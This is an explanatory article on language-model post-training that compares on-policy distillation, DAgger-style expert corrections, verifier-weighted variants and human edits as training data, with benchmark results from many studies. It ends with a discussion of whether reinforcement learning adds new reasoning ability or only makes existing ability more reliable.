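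A student trained by imitation is prone to compounding error, in which one mistake puts it in a situation absent from its training and it fails to recover. In the worst case, its total error grows with the square of the task's length, according to Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. Suppose a task takes 30 turns and the student has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each one. If it always recovers by the next turn, it spends an average of 0.3 turns off course. If it never recovers, the average is 4.2 turns. In a 60-turn task, the averages are 0.6 turns with recovery and 15.2 without.

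Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far students drift from their teacher. They took two models trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's software-repair trajectories, ran them and Claude on ten faults, and compared the histories turn by turn. The distance between student and teacher dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising.

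Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the student on the task, with the expert taking some of the turns.
2. At every state the run reaches, record what the expert would do there.
3. Add these pairs of state and expert action to the dataset.
4. Train the student on the whole dataset, then start again with the expert taking fewer turns.

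The student then learns what to do after its own mistakes, and the bound on its error grows linearly with the task's length instead of quadratically.

### Grading every token

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to single tokens. The student writes a completion, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. If P is the student's probability for the token and Q the teacher's, the token's reward is

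log Q − log P

Suppose the student has reached the point of stating a count, and only two tokens are possible.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16" | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.81 |
| "17" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |

The average reward is 0.4 × 0.81 − 0.6 × 1.79, or −0.75. The reverse KL divergence between the two models is this number without the minus sign, 0.75. "Reverse" means that the average is over the student's tokens, whereas SFT on a teacher's text averages over the teacher's tokens. One average update with a step size of 1 on the tokens' scores lowers the probability of "17" from 0.6 to about 0.30.

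A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information per completion, and 0.29 bits if the student passes one time in twenty. On-policy distillation gives a separate score for each token, so a 1,000-token completion yields 1,000 scores. It also works on problems where every attempt fails, which give GRPO no signal.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows how specific these grades can be. A question asks how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalised the tokens that began the misguided phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

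Grading takes little computation because the teacher reads the completion, which can be unfinished, in one pass instead of writing its own. But the developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out models that supply only text. The usual form of the method also requires both models to share a vocabulary. The method can't reinforce a token the student never writes, so developers usually run SFT on the teacher's solutions first.

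In work published in 2024, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced on-policy distillation for language models and compared several measures of divergence. Thinking Machines Lab built on that work and also names DAgger as an inspiration.

### Score and compute against reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on a teacher's solutions. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

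| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher's solutions only | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation. Unlike reinforcement learning, it also raised pass@64, so the student could solve some problems that it could not solve before.

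Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on solutions to 400,000 problems brought the model to 60 percent on AIME 2024, and 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70 percent. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed about 2 million problems to reach 70 percent. The estimated saving in computation is ninefold if the solutions already exist and about thirtyfold if a teacher has to write them. Both estimates depend on the extrapolation and are based on the computation for a teacher of 32 billion parameters, although the actual teacher was the finished Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better.

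These figures don't include training the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained the base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation in total. Copying a strategy takes far less computation than finding it, so developers benefit if they already have a suitable teacher, but not if they must train one for a single student.

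The method can also work with very few problems. A student trained on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 completions per step, roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. In reinforcement learning on one repeated problem, the student often memorises the answer, whereas in this method it has to match the teacher's probabilities throughout each completion.

An earlier version of a model can act as the teacher to restore skills that narrow training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with general chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18 to 36 percent but lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79 percent. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83 percent and raised the company score to 41 percent.

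Distillation does not always score higher than GRPO. In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) trained two base models without SFT first, using Qwen3-8B as the teacher. On three maths tests, the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 27.5 percent with either method, while the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 34.6 percent with distillation and 35.8 percent with GRPO. Distillation still got more out of each completion, since it used only one per problem and GRPO used eight.

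### When following the teacher makes the student worse

The teacher's probabilities measure how likely it would be to write a solution, not whether the solution is correct. It may give high probability to a plausible wrong solution, so training does not steer the student away from it. It may also give low probability to a correct solution that uses a method the teacher would not use, and training then makes the student less likely to produce that solution. The risk is greatest where the student's text is very different from anything the teacher would write.

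Even a teacher that is right about the best route can mislead a student that can't follow it. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, worked out when this happens. They consider a single choice of token and move the student's probabilities slightly toward the teacher's, while the student still writes everything after that token as before. For each possible token, let A be log Q − log P, and let V be the student's chance of a correct final answer if it continues from there. The student's expected reward then changes at the rate

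covariance of A and V

with the average taken over the student's own choices. If the covariance is negative, a small step toward the teacher brings the two models closer together and lowers the pass rate.

Suppose a student starts half of its solutions with algebra and half by listing cases. It correctly finishes 20 percent of the algebraic solutions and 60 percent of the solutions that list cases, for a pass rate of 40 percent. The teacher, which is good at algebra, chooses algebra 90 percent of the time. The covariance is −0.22, and if the student chose algebra as often as the teacher does, its pass rate would fall to 24 percent.

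The result covers one choice, with everything after it held fixed. In real training the teacher also grades the later steps, so the student may get better at algebra and make up for the loss. How often the teacher and the verifier disagree is a separate empirical question. In *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between the two within groups of completions for the same problem. It was positive on average throughout training, but near zero or negative in a substantial minority of groups. The teacher is therefore a useful guide most of the time, which fits the large gains from plain distillation.

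Training can also break down on a narrow task. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters learned logic puzzles from a teacher with 8 billion. With plain on-policy distillation, the student improved at first, but its performance collapsed midway through training, and it remained below the teacher even after recovering. With a variant proposed in the paper, the student finished above the teacher's score of 64.5 percent.

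### Using the verifier to correct the teacher

Where a task has a verifier, its score can show which of the teacher's grades to trust. The simplest way is a gate, as in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026), which compares the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the whole completion and trains only where the comparison agrees with the verifier.

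| Completion | Teacher gives it a higher probability than the student | Teacher gives it a lower probability |
|---|---|---|
| correct | train on the teacher's grades | discard |
| wrong | discard | train on the teacher's grades |

With a student of 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher of 14 billion, adding the gate to distillation raised the student's average on six tests from 44.0 to 46.9 percent when answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the gate raised the average from 50.9 to 53.7 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for the untrained student. Distillation lowered the student's score for following instructions from 52.1 percent to 46.3 without the gate and 48.6 with it.

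The gate's test for whether a completion succeeded is based on its GRPO advantage, which is zero when every completion in a group is correct. As written, the gate therefore treats all the completions in such a group as wrong.

Xu and colleagues keep every completion and adjust the weight of each token. On a correct completion, tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does gain weight, and the others lose it. On a wrong completion, the opposite happens. With the chosen setting, the method has a noticeable effect only on the few tokens where the models differ sharply. A token with a typical disagreement changes in weight by about 0.05 percent before rescaling. Where the disagreement is a thousand times larger, tokens that gain weight end up with 2.7 times the weight of those that lose it.

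Shi and colleagues instead adjust how far the student should move. For each problem they compute the correlation c between the verifier's scores and the teacher's preferences, measured relative to the student before training. The student then trains toward a target proportional to

Q^(1 + 0.25c) × P₀^(−0.25c)

where P₀ is the probability under the untrained student. In the two-token example, with the student as it stood before training, the teacher gives "16" a probability of 0.9. The target is about 0.95 when teacher and verifier agree perfectly and 0.82 when they disagree perfectly. Even complete disagreement therefore leaves the target much closer to the teacher than to the student's original 0.4. About 65 percent of the groups of four completions had identical scores, which leaves c undefined, and for these the method uses a fixed push slightly beyond the teacher.

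GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage. Chen and Pang add a term from the teacher that averages zero over the completion, so the verifier's score still sets the average credit and the teacher only shifts credit between tokens. Unlike the dense rewards computed by sampling new endings, this term needs only one extra pass by the teacher.

| Study | Student's parameters | Plain on-policy distillation | With the verifier | Gain in points |
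|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 44.0% | 46.9% | 2.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 42.7% | 46.2% | 3.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 billion | 48.4% | 50.8% | 2.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 50.9% | 53.3% | 2.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | 4 billion | 64.7% | 66.4% | 1.7 |
| Chen and Pang, with GRPO | 1.7 billion | 27.5% | 29.9% | 2.4 |
| Chen and Pang, with GRPO | 4 billion | 34.6% | 37.6% | 3.0 |

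The tests and teachers differ between studies, so only the gains within a row are meaningful. Those gains are consistent but small compared with the gains from distillation itself. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, plain distillation had already raised the smaller student from 31.0 to 50.9 percent.

Part of each gain may not come from the verifier. When Shi and colleagues ignored the verifier and pushed the student a fixed distance beyond the teacher, the smaller student still got well over half of the improvement, reaching 52.3 percent. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the verifier's scores between completions in a single run, their method kept about half of its lead over plain distillation on three tests. The two controls suggest that correct verdicts add one or two points in these experiments.

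Simply adding the GRPO objective to distillation improved Xu and colleagues' smaller student by 1.1 points but Shi and colleagues' by only 0.1.

A more computationally demanding method directly estimates whether each grade will help. In *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) take a trial training step, sample new completions from the changed student, and use their scores to compute how each token's grade affected the reward. They then undo the step and repeat it with new weights on the tokens. These weights can be negative, which moves the student away from the teacher on those tokens. With the same number of training completions, this beat the best competing method on six maths tests by 6.5 points for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and by 2.5 points for one with 4 billion, though the scoring required additional computation.

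### Corrections in tasks with many turns

Long tasks give a student more chances to make mistakes. They also make on-policy distillation less effective early in training, because an untrained student often fails early in an attempt, and the teacher then grades steps taken when there is no realistic chance of success. In agent tasks, a teacher can instead take over and act.

Lauffer and colleagues let the student begin a software repair and hand over to the expert at a random turn, up to turn 30. In one example, the student failed to locate the fault in 29 turns, and the expert then found it and wrote a working repair. They keep only the trajectories that pass the software's tests, and train the student on the expert's turns alone. This method produces a finished repair that the verifier can check, whereas in classic DAgger the expert supplies one action at a time.

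On SWE-bench Verified, this method improved on imitation of complete expert trajectories by a relative 14 percent for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student fixed 31.2 percent of the faults before either kind of training, 36.0 percent after training on 3,000 complete expert trajectories, and 39.0 percent after training on 961 of those plus 961 corrected ones.

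The results depended heavily on which turns and trajectories were in the training data. When the training included the student's own turns, the larger model's best result fell from 40.0 to 31.8 percent, although the smaller model's did not change. About 8 percent of the smaller model's trajectories that passed the tests contained loops, such as reading files 20 times in a row. Leaving these trajectories in the training data lowered its score on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of faults, from 17 to 11 percent, below the 13.3 percent it had scored before training.

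Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. At each turn, the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. The teacher writes what it would do at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on that text with ordinary SFT. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 programming model. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified faults that each student fixed.

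| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| on-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixing turns beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. The first gap is about 18 faults and could be chance on its own, but the methods rank in the same order for both students. On 100 other faults, mixing turns led by one fault for the smaller student and three for the larger. GRPO's poor result is weak evidence about the method, because it trained on 293 tasks and the others had 2,338 available.

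The mixed method's advantage was clearest early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, it fixed 20 of 100 test faults and on-policy distillation fixed 13, as expected if weak students waste their first attempts. Li and colleagues also measured the reverse KL divergence between the smaller student and the teacher on the student's own trajectories. Under SFT it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while under the mixed method it stayed near 0.10. This is direct evidence that the corrections reduced drift, as intended.

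Both correction methods need only the teacher's text, so they also work with commercial models whose token probabilities are private. In the turn-by-turn version, however, the teacher must write a response at every turn, including those where the student acts, so a 30-turn trajectory requires 30 teacher responses.

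## What human corrections add

A human correction is a model's output that a person has rewritten. The table compares it with other kinds of human feedback, using the counting problem whose answer is 16 as the example.

| Feedback | What the person supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | a score for one output | 2 out of 5 |
| Preference | a choice between two outputs | the first solution is better than the second |
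| Demonstration | a new solution, written from scratch | a full solution that ends in 16 |
| Correction | a changed version of the model's attempt | the same text with the forgotten filter added and 33 changed to 16 |

A correction shows what the model should have written, whereas ratings and preferences only indicate how good an output is. It also implies a preference, since the editor meant the new version to be better than the old one. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) suggest using corrections as preferences in machine translation, where earlier research had found that choosing between two outputs was less reliable than rating them on a five-point scale.

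Unlike a demonstration, a correction also keeps most of the model's own wording. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose a corrected solution has 100 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the 95 it wrote and 0.05 to each of the 5 that a person changed. Measuring the push on each token as 1 minus its probability gives a total of 9.5 for the model's own tokens and 4.75 for the changed ones, so a third of the push falls on the 5 percent of tokens that needed fixing. In a demonstration, that share would be smaller because SFT would also push hard on unfamiliar phrasing throughout the text.

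### A problem that fails every time

If a model fails a counting problem in all 64 samples, rejection-sampled fine-tuning (RFT) and GRPO can't learn anything from that problem. More sampling may produce a correct answer, because a model with a 1 percent pass rate still has about a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row. At much lower pass rates, the first success can take thousands of samples, whereas one human-corrected solution gives SFT a target immediately.

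A single correction may teach the model to solve only that problem. It helps with other problems if it shows a reusable step that the model was missing. If the correction raises the pass rate on similar problems to a few percent, the model can then learn from those problems through RFT and GRPO.

Counting problems do not need human corrections, because the program that generates them could also write out the steps. Human corrections make more sense where neither a program nor a larger model can produce a correct solution.

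### Three ways to train on an edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) analyses three ways to use people's edits to a model's drafts. Each example contains a request, the model's draft and the edited text.

The first method imitates the edited text. This is ordinary SFT, which maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ log P(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)

The second trains the model to prefer the edited text to the draft. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common algorithm for learning from preferences, maximises

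(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( β log [P(y′ᵢ | xᵢ) / P_ref(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)] − β log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ)] )

P_ref is the probability under the model before training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5. With β = 1, making the edited text twice as likely and the draft half as likely raises σ to 0.8. Because the formula only compares the two ratios, σ also rises when both texts become less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls by a larger factor.

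The third method treats the amount of editing as a cost c, such as the number of tokens the person inserted, deleted or replaced. It first trains a cost model f to predict this number by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − cᵢ)²

Reinforcement learning then minimises the average of

f(x, y) + β log [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

over the model's own outputs. The second term discourages drift from the original model. For their analysis, Misra and colleagues replace f with the highest cost that any model consistent with the data would predict, so that training cannot exploit an estimate that is too low.

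Edit distance is a poor substitute for a verifier where one exists. Replacing "33" with "16" changes one token and makes a wrong answer right, while rewording ten sentences changes far more tokens and may not affect correctness.

Imitation works best when people edit thoroughly, because the model also copies the flaws that editors leave in. By the analysis, if an editor has at least a 0.3 probability of turning any draft into the ideal text, the edits remove at least 30 percent of the distance between the model's outputs and the ideal. Imitation may still leave up to 70 percent of that distance, however many examples there are.

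The other two methods have no such limit in theory. Preference training needs drafts and edits that cover the range of texts the model might write. It also assumes that editors change worse texts into better ones more often than the reverse, in a fixed proportion. The cost method needs a cost that is simple to predict and a starting model that already gives good texts a reasonable probability. For all three methods, halving the error from limited data takes about four times as many edits.

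### Combining the methods, with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested imitation, preference training and two combinations of them on Llama-3.1-8B. They left out the cost method because it was hard to implement. One combination adds the imitation objective to the preference objective during training. The other keeps all the trained models and chooses among them during use. It favours those whose outputs have needed the least editing but occasionally tries the rest.

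Qwen3-32B simulated the users by editing the drafts to match a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points" or "brief". A thorough user applied the whole list, while a partial user applied a random part of it each time. The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails for each kind of user. In the test, a thorough user edited 200 new outputs. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the model's output, so lower is better.

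| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| both objectives in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| choice between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, when the edits were partial, imitation helped much less with summaries, and preference training did better than imitation on both tasks. Combining the objectives was by far the best approach for summaries, but preference training alone was at least as good for emails. Choosing between models was never the best method. Misra and colleagues recommend it because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but its gap of 0.159 was effectively tied with the combined objective's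 0.161.

These results concern style and come from a simulated user with a fixed list of wishes, which is probably more consistent than real people. Preference training and the combined objective also tended to produce endless repetition, which Misra and colleagues cut off before measuring the edits.

### People repairing a small model's programs

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment to correcting a small model between rounds of training. They used CodeGen-Mono, a programming model with 6.1 billion parameters, and selected the short Python problems from MBPP that it had failed in all 30 samples.

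For each problem, a paid annotator chose a failed program that looked easy to fix, explained in writing what was wrong, and repaired it with as few changes as possible. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 44 of these examples to repair programs using written feedback. Given feedback on failed programs for another 128 problems, the copy produced at least one program that passed the tests for 78 of them. They then fine-tuned the original model on one such program per problem. The table compares the resulting model with models fine-tuned on programs from other sources for the same problems, all tested on 100 new problems.

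| Source of the training programs | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 26% | 59% |
| the benchmark's reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| the model's repairs, using people's feedback | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, using its own feedback | 19–25% | 55–59% |

Training on the human repairs raised pass@1 by 7 points, while training on the reference solutions lowered it by 4. Both sets were correct, but the reference solutions included more programs to which the original model assigned very low probability. This supports the idea that corrections are easier to learn from than demonstrations.

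Written feedback did 3 points better than direct repairs, but with 100 test problems that difference could easily be chance. Each annotation included both feedback and a repair, and on average took 27 minutes and cost $23. At that rate, the 78 direct repairs took about 35 hours and cost about $1,800, and the 122 pieces of feedback took about 55 hours and cost about $2,800. Either way, each point of improvement cost between $250 and $290.

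InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was a poor substitute for people in this experiment. In 14 percent of a sample of 50 pieces of feedback, it found nothing to fix in a program that had failed its tests. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues expected the gap between model and human feedback to narrow as models improved, and larger models have since become useful correctors. The experiment ran for only one round, so it doesn't show whether a second set of corrections would have helped as much.

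### Translators' edits

Translation offers far more human corrections, because companies already pay people to edit machine output. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) used English–German edits from the software company SAP. SAP's dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", and the right one depends on whether the word refers to goods, data or a phone call. In each of the 123,518 training examples, an editor had replaced one dictionary translation with another. A program can check the model's translation by looking for the editor's term in it.

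| Model | Terms translated as the editor chose |
|---|---|
| random choice from the dictionary | 24.9% |
| Tower 7B, before training | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1, without the dictionary | 43.5% |
| Tower 7B, imitating the edited translations | 53.7% |
| then imitating only the corrected terms | 56.1% |
| then imitation and preference training, on terms and whole texts | 56.3% |

Imitation produced most of the gain and made the small model more accurate than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 37.1 percent when its prompt included the dictionary's options. A second stage that focused on the corrected terms added about 2 more points, and training on preferences hardly improved on that. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because editors differ in the terms they choose.

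The edits came from several translation systems over several years, so they did not target Tower's own mistakes. None of the training runs used translations written from scratch, so the study cannot show whether edits teach more than such translations would.

Other developers now replace the human editor with a language model. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, describes human edits as scarce and hard to scale, and uses a stronger model to edit the drafts instead.

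### When an edit contains facts the model never saw

Training a model on users' edits to its drafts assumes that the model could have written the corrected text. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found that this is often false for medical notes. They studied 30,000 real encounters in which a clinician edited a note that a commercial product had drafted from the clinician's conversation with a patient. They estimate that over 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a clinician may have added a recent test result or something a colleague mentioned.

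A human correction that adds a test result can be accurate and still be a bad training target. The model can't derive the result from its input, so training on the correction teaches it to invent plausible results.

The estimate of 45 percent is rough. A language model flagged 57 percent of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 notes by hand and confirmed 80 percent of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6 percent. With only 20 notes checked, the true figure could plausibly be from about 33 to 52 percent, or higher if the language model missed many unsupported changes.

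The real edits are private, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly synthetic dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters wrote summaries of patients' hospital stays from earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's actual summary, so every added fact came from a real clinician. Nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 edits and found them all reasonable.

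GPT-5.5 also classified every change by whether the earlier notes supported it, and Jeong and colleagues undid the unsupported ones. They fine-tuned each model on its own edited drafts (3,302 to 4,775 per model), with and without this filter. The table shows results for two of the models. The first measure compares the medical terms in the model's summary with those in the clinician's, after removing details that the notes did not support.

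| Model and training | Overlap in medical terms (0 to 1) | Statements the notes support | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, original | 0.230 | 86.4% | 2.32 |
| Gemma-3-4B, raw edits | 0.359 | 79.9% | 2.14 |
| Gemma-3-4B, filtered edits | 0.355 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, filtered edits | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

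Training on raw edits made the summaries more like a clinician's but added unsupported content. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the same pattern, with overlap rising from 0.290 to 0.363 and accuracy falling from 2.92 to 1.95. With filtered edits, Gemma and Qwen kept more than 90 percent of the gain in overlap. Support for individual statements in their summaries ended close to its starting level, and Gemma's accuracy score rose well above its own.

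A further experiment on Qwen shows that the unsupported changes caused most of the loss in accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues removed 0, 30, 50, 75 and 100 percent of them, the accuracy score was 1.94, 2.21, 2.40, 2.72 and 3.32, respectively. The overlap stayed between 0.371 and 0.382, so the unsupported changes had contributed almost nothing to the improvement in overlap.

Nurse practitioners compared the trained models' summaries with the original models' for ten hospital stays, judging only how well the notes supported each summary. Summaries from the models trained on raw edits were worse in eight cases and better in two. Summaries from the models trained on filtered edits were better in three cases, equal in six and worse in one.

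Removing changes that seemed to reflect one clinician's taste made the Qwen and Llama summaries better supported but reduced their overlap with the clinicians' summaries. The classifier agreed with experts on only 52 percent of judgments about whether a change reflected personal taste, compared with 75 to 80 percent of judgments about whether the notes supported it.

The quality of the filter matters too. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering, Qwen's accuracy score reached only 2.85. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the edits, so filtering real edits could be harder.

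Demonstrations can have the same fault. Fine-tuning on the summaries that clinicians wrote from scratch also made all three models' outputs less well supported. Before using either kind of text, a developer can ask whether a person who saw only the model's input could have written it.

### Correcting the reference answers instead

In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people correct the training problems and reference answers for database queries. Experts checked about 2,500 items from BIRD, a widely used dataset of questions and queries. They found errors in 61 percent of the items and in 52 percent of the reference queries. One question asked about posts with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query counted posts with more than 10.

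The table shows the effect on Kimi-K2.6, using two versions of a test that experts had also corrected.

| Change | Test with some unclear questions | Fully corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning on the original items | −7.0 points | −5.0 points |
| reinforcement learning on the corrected items | +7.2 points | +5.0 points |
| a better reward, added to the corrected items | +2.8 points | +3.8 points |

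The first two rows compare the trained model with the original, and the third gives the further gain. Training on the original items made the model worse, even though there were 3.8 times as many of them as corrected items. The better reward gave less credit to queries that matched the reference result only by luck and penalised the model for skipping required checks on the background facts in the prompt. Unlike the corrections, this change needed no human work on individual items.

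Some of the gain may come from learning the experts' conventions, since the same researchers helped to correct the test. But Qwen3-235B also scored 11.8 and 14.0 points higher on two versions of Spider2, a separate benchmark, when trained on the corrected items instead of the originals. Both models are far larger than those with 4 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in small models is uncertain.

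To correct the items, experts reviewed each one two to four times, for a total of at least 5,000 reviews. Even at ten minutes each, the reviews would take more than 800 hours, compared with about 55 hours for the programming feedback. A language model could not replace the experts because it found only 24.5 percent of the errors, although 90.6 percent of the errors it reported were real.

A corrected reference answer is more useful for training than a corrected output. Zhu, Choi and colleagues sampled 16 queries each time a problem came up, so one corrected reference improved 16 scores. The reference also remains useful for training the next model. A corrected output supplies one target text and becomes less useful as the model stops making that mistake.

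The evidence for choosing between correcting outputs and correcting references or the verifier is limited. The programming study is small and old, the translation edits did not target the trained model's mistakes, and the other two experiments with edits used simulated editors. None of these studies compared the models that result when people spend the same number of hours on each kind of correction.

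When a problem fails in all 64 samples, it still makes sense to check the reference and the verifier first. The model may have been right, as in the counting experiment, where the first verifier rejected correct answers because of their format. If so, fixing the reference or the verifier lets RFT and GRPO use answers the model already gives. If the model was wrong, the person checking has already read the problem and some of the attempts, and can then correct one of them.

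## Repeated training and the limits of what it can add

A second round of training can help because the model now solves some problems it failed before, and those solutions enter the training data. If training on easier problems raises the pass rate on a hard one from 0.5 to 5 percent, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight samples rises from 4 to 34 percent.

Later rounds of training usually improve the model less. As it masters more problems, fewer remain for it to learn from, and it still learns nothing from those it never solves. Its answers also become more alike, and wrong answers that pass the check accumulate from round to round.

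In 2023, ReST-EM's test accuracy on MATH rose little after the first round of training, and on APPS it fell in the second, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. More recently, three rounds of RFT on the counting task closed only about 30 percent of the gap with GRPO.

Long reinforcement learning runs can slow down in the same way. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

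| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on new problems rose by about 15 points in the first 150 training steps and by only 3 in the next 300. Accuracy on the training problems rose by about 16 points in each period, so most of the later improvement did not carry over to new problems. Meanwhile, the share of new problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by 5 points.

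### Reliability or new ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training could raise its single-attempt accuracy from 5 to 90 percent without enabling it to solve anything new.

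Real gains from reinforcement learning can come on problems the model could already solve some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before that training, the model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 samples, with an average pass rate of 23.5 percent.

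Yue and colleagues made the broadest case for the reliability view by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

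The trained models mostly solved problems that the untrained models also solved. On AIME 2024, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the untrained model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, all but one of which the untrained model had also solved.

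Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, and they concluded that the untrained model already contained the reasoning. This part of their evidence is thin because it comes from 16 solutions to each of two problems. In contrast, fine-tuning on a larger teacher's solutions raised a student's success rate at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combined the two methods. It used a teacher's guidance near the student's limit, followed by reinforcement learning, and raised both pass@1 and pass@256.

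Even if RLVR only makes a model more reliable, it can be very useful, because most users want one answer. After 450 training steps, the model in the table solved 28.3 percent of new problems on a single attempt, far below the 69.1 percent that the untrained model solved within 256 attempts.

### Longer runs

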